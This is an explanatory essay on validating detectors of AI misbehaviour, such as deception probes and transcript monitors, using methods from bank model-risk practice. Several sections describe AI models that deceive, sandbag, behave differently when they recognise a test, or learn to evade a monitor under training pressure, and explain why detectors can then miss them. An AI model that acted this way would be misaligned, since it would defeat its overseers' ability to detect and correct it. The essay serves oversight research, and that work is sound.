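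The activations may contain the information a probe needs even when the probe fails. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on roleplayed deception with Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROCs were 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on a sandbagging dataset. Probes trained directly on these datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95.

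They then described the activations by their 100 main directions of variation and searched for the few that transferred best. With 8 to 15 of these directions, a probe trained only on roleplay did nearly as well as one trained on the target data. The search used labels from the target data, which a developer facing an unknown kind of deception wouldn't have. They also had a language model choose the directions without target data, using descriptions of what the directions seemed to represent. This raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading dataset but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

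*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, October 2026) compared five probes on the same 8B model. Three had an AUROC of exactly 1 on held-out examples similar to the training data. On two unfamiliar deception datasets pooled together, the five probes had AUROCs between 0.571 and 0.722, and at an FPR of 1% they caught only 1.8% to 7.5% of deceptive responses. Even the highest of these detection rates gives a likelihood ratio of only 7.5, so if 0.1% of responses were deceptive, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct.

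The pooled result combines very different results on two datasets. In the AI Liar dataset, the honest and deceptive examples contain the same answer, and only the system prompt makes it true or false. The training data has a similar design, and four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on AI Liar. In the roleplaying dataset, the answers differ, and the best probe scored 0.706. Transfer thus depended heavily on how closely the new data resembled the training data. However, AI Liar has only 54 examples, and the doubts about fictional lies discussed earlier apply to the roleplaying labels.

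Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most plausible reason their probes did worse than earlier ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.964 on the same roleplaying dataset with a 70B model. Size may well matter, but its effect was small in the one direct comparison that Bajwa and Poesio cite, where a probe for high-stakes situations scored 0.887 on an 8B model and 0.916 on a 70B one. None of this work tested the leading models of late 2026, so a developer can't assume that probes will transfer well or badly to them.

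### False alarm rates that differ by source

Thresholds can also fail to transfer when the ranking is good, as happened with Gao's threshold for prompt injection. In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues published a larger example. The thresholds of their hacking probe, meant to flag at most 5% of benign transcripts, flagged 5.4% on the test set, but the rate varied widely by source:

| Source of transcripts | Transcripts | Benign ones flagged | Harmful ones detected |
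|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attack campaign | 2,145 | 2.5% | 97.8% |
| Real deployment | 3,277 | 6.9% | 92.5% |
| Handshake (data vendor) | 429 | 9.6% | 98.1% |
| Gray Swan | 431 | 19.3% | 89.8% |

On a separate set of 3,217 benign coding sessions, the same thresholds flagged only 0.56%. The Gray Swan figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points, but the difference between the synthetic and deployment data is far larger than chance would explain. A developer who had tested the probe only on synthetic attacks would have expected about a third as many false alarms as occurred in deployment.

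If the invented detector's FPR varied as much, its 99,900 honest trajectories could produce from about 560 to 19,300 false alarms a month, depending on who used the agent. An average FPR is therefore useful only alongside the mix of sources behind it. Because nearly all traffic is honest, developers need few labels to get a rough estimate of the rate for each source.

### When the model responds to the detector

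The changes described so far were not responses to the detector, but borrowers can learn how a credit score works and adapt to it. A company might repay a loan just before its balance-sheet date and borrow the money again the following week, which improves its accounts without making it any safer. As more companies do this, the score becomes less useful. The bank will eventually notice, because it can still observe missed payments, and backtesting will show too many defaults in the good grades.

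A deceptive model removes that safeguard, because if it hides its misbehaviour from the detector, it may also hide it from the reviewer who supplies the label. The score and the recorded outcome would then both be wrong, and a backtest would miss the error because the predicted and observed rates would both be low. A change in a model's weights also affects every copy at once, whereas gaming by borrowers spreads gradually from one company to the next.

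A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models can often detect when developers are evaluating them, and that researchers have built models which deliberately underperform in tests. If a model misbehaves only when it detects no sign of a test, the test set may contain no examples of that misbehaviour. More test cases of the same kind would narrow the interval around the AUROC but would not make the AUROC apply to deployment. Random audits of real traffic are better, if reviewers can recognise the misbehaviour.

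Training can produce a similar problem without the model being aware of it. If developers penalise responses that a detector flags, the model may learn to stop deceiving or to deceive in ways the detector misses, and either would lower the number of alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues review earlier work that found models can learn to evade a monitor when training directly rewards low monitor scores, although one study prevented this by limiting how far the model could change from its starting point.

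Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a less direct use of a detector. A probe flags responses that may be lies for a reliable but expensive labeller to judge. A cheap labeller, which tends to prefer lies that sound good, judges the rest. In their simulation, training favoured a lie over the truth 73% of the time when the probe had missed the lie and 12% when it had flagged it. The trained model therefore learned from the lies the probe missed as well as from those it caught.

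With a probe that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of the trained model's responses at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. Penalising every flagged response, without using the expensive labeller, worked about as well. Retraining the probe on the new model's activations hardly changed the rates of undetected deception, so there was no sign that the model had evaded the probe by altering its activations. These results are encouraging, but they include only one run for the largest model and cover only lies that a reader could detect from the conversation.

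The probe transferred less well to other data. When its training data matched the task, it flagged less than 3% of truthful responses at a TPR of 90% in all models above 1 billion parameters. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it on MASK instead, that figure exceeded 30% for the Qwen models. When they trained it on text by other models but applied it to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own responses, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high TPRs. The MASK-trained probes did nearly as well on undetected lies, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have missed the increase in false positives.

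A TPR measured before such training therefore doesn't apply afterwards. Training is more likely to remove lies the detector catches than lies it misses, so the detector will probably catch a smaller share of those that remain. Suppose the invented detector's developers used it in training and the number of misbehaving trajectories fell from 100 to 45 a month, and 40 of those 45 were of a kind the detector had always missed. The model would be better, but the detector's TPR would have fallen from 60% to 11%, and anyone judging by its five true alarms a month would greatly underestimate the remaining misbehaviour. To measure what remains, the developers need random audits, and preferably a second detector that wasn't used in training.

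## Reaching a verdict and having it reviewed

After a detector is tested, someone has to use the results to decide what a team may do with it, and someone else has to check that decision. Banks have had to organise both steps since their own ratings began to determine how much capital they must hold.

### How banks reach a decision

The Basel Committee's *Update on work of the Accord Implementation Group related to validation* (2005) sets out six principles. The second column shows how each one applies to a detector.

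| Basel principle | Applied to a detector |
|---|---|
| Validation assesses how well a bank's risk estimates predict, and how the bank uses its ratings. | Test the predicted rates as well as the ranking, and check that reviewers act on alarms. |
| The bank has primary responsibility for validation. | The developer produces the evidence, and outsiders check it. |
| Validation is iterative. | Repeat the tests when the model, tasks or users change. |
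| There is no single validation method. | With only 20 positives, combine several weak tests. |
| Validation has quantitative and qualitative elements. | Read the labelling instructions and the code as well as the figures. |
| Independent people review the process and its results. | The team that built the detector doesn't approve its own tests. |

The qualitative part of validation covers a rating system's data, documentation, controls and everyday use. Tasche notes a common view that this part matters at least as much as the statistical part. Two errors described earlier show why, since a confidence interval around the AUROC would have revealed neither. One probe averaged its scores over whole responses but used a threshold derived from single tokens. Another detector had a near-perfect AUROC because it relied on words such as "2026".

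The verdict can fall between pass and fail. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank whose model does not perform as expected considers whether to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it. If the bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it can limit the model's use or monitor its performance more closely. Detector developers can also judge a detector separately for each use. It may be good enough to choose which trajectories people read, but not to justify running an agent unattended.

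### Comparing with another detector

Backtesting requires outcomes, and the Basel Committee concedes that it may be difficult for portfolios with few defaults. Banks must also compare their estimates with relevant external data, for example by benchmarking their own grades against a rating agency's grades for the same borrowers. If the two grades for a borrower differ sharply, someone should find out why, though either could be wrong. This comparison is of limited use in continental Europe, where Tasche notes that agencies rate only a minority of corporate borrowers.

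The developers of a detector can run a second detector, such as another company's transcript monitor, on the same trajectories. Finding the cases where the two give different results requires no labels, and reviewers can start with those cases.

Once reviewers have checked the alarms from both the detector and the monitor, the overlap gives a rough estimate of how much misbehaviour both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many reappear in the next. Suppose reviewers confirm 60 misbehaving trajectories among the detector's alarms and 50 among the monitor's, with 30 in both. The monitor caught half of the detector's 60. If it also caught half of all misbehaving trajectories, the total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Reviewers have confirmed 80 of these, so the detector and monitor both missed an estimated 20.

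This estimate assumes that the two detectors miss cases independently. If both miss the same 40 of the 100 misbehaving trajectories, the 50 that the monitor finds are all among the 60 that the detector finds. The estimated total is then 60 × 50 / 50 = 60, which leaves out the 40 that both missed. Agreement between detectors is therefore weak evidence that they have found every case.

A benchmark can also show whether a new detector is worth having. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) proposes that an AI agent helping a bank to validate models should get credit for detection only when it finds faults that the bank's existing automatic checks don't already report. In a trial of the scoring method, four deliberately flawed sets of scripted answers each found three of five planted faults, but the automatic checks had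 already reported all three, so none of the four earned credit for detection. No real agent has taken the test yet. By the same rule, if a transcript monitor already catches the 12 misbehaving trajectories above the invented detector's threshold, the detector's alarms add nothing, whatever its AUROC.

### Independent challenge and the US rules

US regulators call the critical review of a model "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve expects it to come from people with the expertise to judge the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. Ahmadi Achachlouei describes the usual arrangement as three lines of defence: the model's developers, independent validators, and internal auditors who check the validators.

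The same paper illustrates why a developer's own checks aren't enough. Three earlier versions of its test software passed all of their own checks (15, 41 and 62 respectively) but contained defects that made the results misleading. Later reviews found nine such defects, and those reviews weren't independent audits either.

Anyone who cites US bank rules as a standard for AI detectors should check which rules are current. The main document was SR 11-7, issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of national banks. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), replaces SR 11-7 outright, although some accounts describe the change as replacing only most of it. The OCC's *Model Risk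 Management* (2026) withdraws the OCC's version.

Both regulators place generative and agentic AI outside the scope of SR 26-2, calling such models "novel and rapidly evolving". Its principles still apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. The regulators don't discuss detectors, but their wording suggests that a bank's activation probe might be in scope because it is a simple statistical classifier, while a language model that reads transcripts would not be. The agents that either detector monitors are out of scope.

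Even for models within its scope, SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone. It contains no pass marks, such as a minimum AUROC. A developer can borrow its questions, but a claim that a detector "meets bank standards" would mean very little. This may change, because the OCC announced in April that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

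### Gao's ladder of claims

Gao offers something closer to a standard for activation probes, in the form of three claims that need increasing amounts of evidence:

1. The signal is present. The developers fixed the probe before testing it, and it ranks held-out cases well.
2. The probe adds to what an observer could see. It improves on a strong detector that reads only the visible record available at the same moment, and the developers report a confidence interval for the gain that treats related cases as one unit.
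3. The alarm rule is valid. The developers have defined how scores become one alarm per unit, set the threshold on separate data and measured the resulting error rates. They also need enough positive cases, evidence that the threshold transfers, and a statement of what errors cost.

A developer can't move up the ladder by redefining the target after the experiment. Finding out whether acting on the alarms does any good requires a separate test.

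None of the four tasks in Gao's audit reached the third level. High-stakes inputs and refusals reached the second level, because adding the probe to the text detector improved detection. Prompt injection and the browser agent stayed at the first. For the browser agent, adding the probe raised the AUROC by 0.022, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.057, so there may have been no gain. For prompt injection, adding the probe lowered the TPR at the 5% limit by 2.6 percentage points.

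Gao also limits what the second claim can mean. A model computes its activations from the text it has read, so an observer with the same text, a copy of the model and unlimited computing power could reproduce them. A probe that outperforms a text detector is therefore better than that particular detector, but it has no access to information that the text lacks, let alone to a hidden intention.

The invented detector's results support the first claim, provided that its developers finalised it before the test. To support the second, they would need to compare it with a good text-only monitor. To support the third, they would need to test it on new honest trajectories, because the threshold was set using the same 400 that gave the measured FPR of zero.

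### An outside review of a safety case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that models pursue harmful aims of their own where they could do great damage. The report bases its argument on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors internal use. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company rated the risk from misalignment in these settings "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

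METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report, and the reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

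The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Readers still have to trust the reviewers' judgement of the withheld examples. Under the Federal Reserve's definition of effective challenge, the review's weak point was METR's standing, because METR could not order changes and needed Anthropic's consent even to publish.

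In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict on a different part of Anthropic's February report, agreeing that the risk from models automating research and development was very low but finding the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Both reviews separate whether a conclusion is probably right from whether the evidence supports it. This distinction matters particularly for monitoring. If the risk is low mainly because models aren't yet capable enough, that reassurance weakens with each more capable model, and the monitoring has to be good enough to compensate.

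Giving evaluators more access doesn't necessarily mean that the public learns more. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR's review of the misalignment section was arranged before those terms. METR had a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. It could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other AI developers.

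In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, also considers AI companies' current safety claims too imprecise to verify or disprove.

### A one-page validation report

One remedy for imprecise claims is to list each one separately, with its evidence and a verdict. The page below does this for the invented detector. "Supported" means the whole 95% interval or bound agrees with the claim. "Unsupported" means the developers could test the claim but haven't, or the result is inconclusive. "Not testable" means they can't currently collect evidence that would settle the claim.

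The event occurs when the agent tells the user something about its work that conflicts with the log. The unit is one trajectory, and the alarm threshold is the highest of 400 honest scores. The test set has 20 misbehaving and 400 honest trajectories, which the developers treat as independent and typical of deployment.

| Claim | Evidence (invented) | Verdict | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
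| The detector ranks cases better than chance. | AUROC 0.95, interval 0.82 to 0.99 | Supported | Faulty labels |
| Its AUROC is at least 0.90. | Same | Unsupported | About 72 misbehaving trajectories, if the measured AUROC stays at 0.95 |
| It catches at least a third of misbehaviour. | 12 of 20, interval 36% to 81% | Supported | Faulty labels |
| It catches at least half. | Same | Unsupported | More than 100 misbehaving trajectories, if it still catches 60% |
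| At most 1% of honest trajectories raise an alarm. | 0 of 400, upper bound 0.75% | Supported | Related trajectories: with four runs of each task, the bound is 3.0% |
| At most 0.1% do. | Same | Unsupported | At least 2,995 honest trajectories |
| At most 0.1% of deployed trajectories misbehave. | An assumption, with no audit | Unsupported | 2,995 clean random audits |
| At least 5% of alarms are correct. | 7% at the assumed base rate, 0.8% if that rate is ten times lower | Unsupported | Review of a month's alarms |
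| It adds to what a text-only monitor finds. | No comparison | Unsupported | Both sets of scores on the same trajectories |
| It will work on the next model version. | No such trajectories exist | Not testable | A full retest after the model is ready |
| It detects an intent to deceive. | The labels record contradictions with the log, not intent | Not testable | A reliable way to label intent |

The decision is to use the detector to choose trajectories for review, but not to treat it as evidence that misbehaviour is rare or as grounds for running the agent unattended. A change in the model, its tools or its users requires repeating the validation.

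Developers who write the claims after seeing the results can choose limits that the detector already meets, such as a false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 0.1%. They should write the claims before seeing the results, and somebody outside the team should check that they did.

### The objection of false precision

Critics could object that such a page looks more exact than it is. Its intervals account for chance in which trajectories entered the test set, but not for wrong labels. Suppose a second reviewer doubts that three of the 12 detected trajectories really misbehaved. Without those three, the detector caught 9 of 17, or 53%, and the interval runs from 28% to 77%. The claim that it catches at least a third of misbehaviour is then no longer supported. A manager who reads only the verdicts would not see that three disputed labels could change the result.

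This objection applies more strongly to models of the wider risks from AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, lists validation among the field's open questions. It reports no consensus on what counts as the state of the art, although the EU's code of practice asks developers to use it. A bank can check its past forecasts against outcomes because some borrowers default in most years, but the catastrophes that many AI risk models address have few or no precedents. A detector of observable misreporting is easier to check because reviewers can audit real trajectories against the log.

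A detailed page makes errors and gaps easier to find, which is the best reply to the objection. In its May review, METR discovered that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR could not have found this from a bare statement that the risk was very low. A page with only the AUROC of 0.95 would be no less misleading about the labels, and would omit that nobody has measured the base rate.

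That reply works only if doubts about labels can change the verdicts. The developers should therefore have a second person label the positive cases without seeing the scores, recalculate each figure without the disputed cases, and report both results. If the target were deceptive intent, all 20 labels would be in doubt. The developers should then mark every claim about accuracy "not testable" and give no interval.
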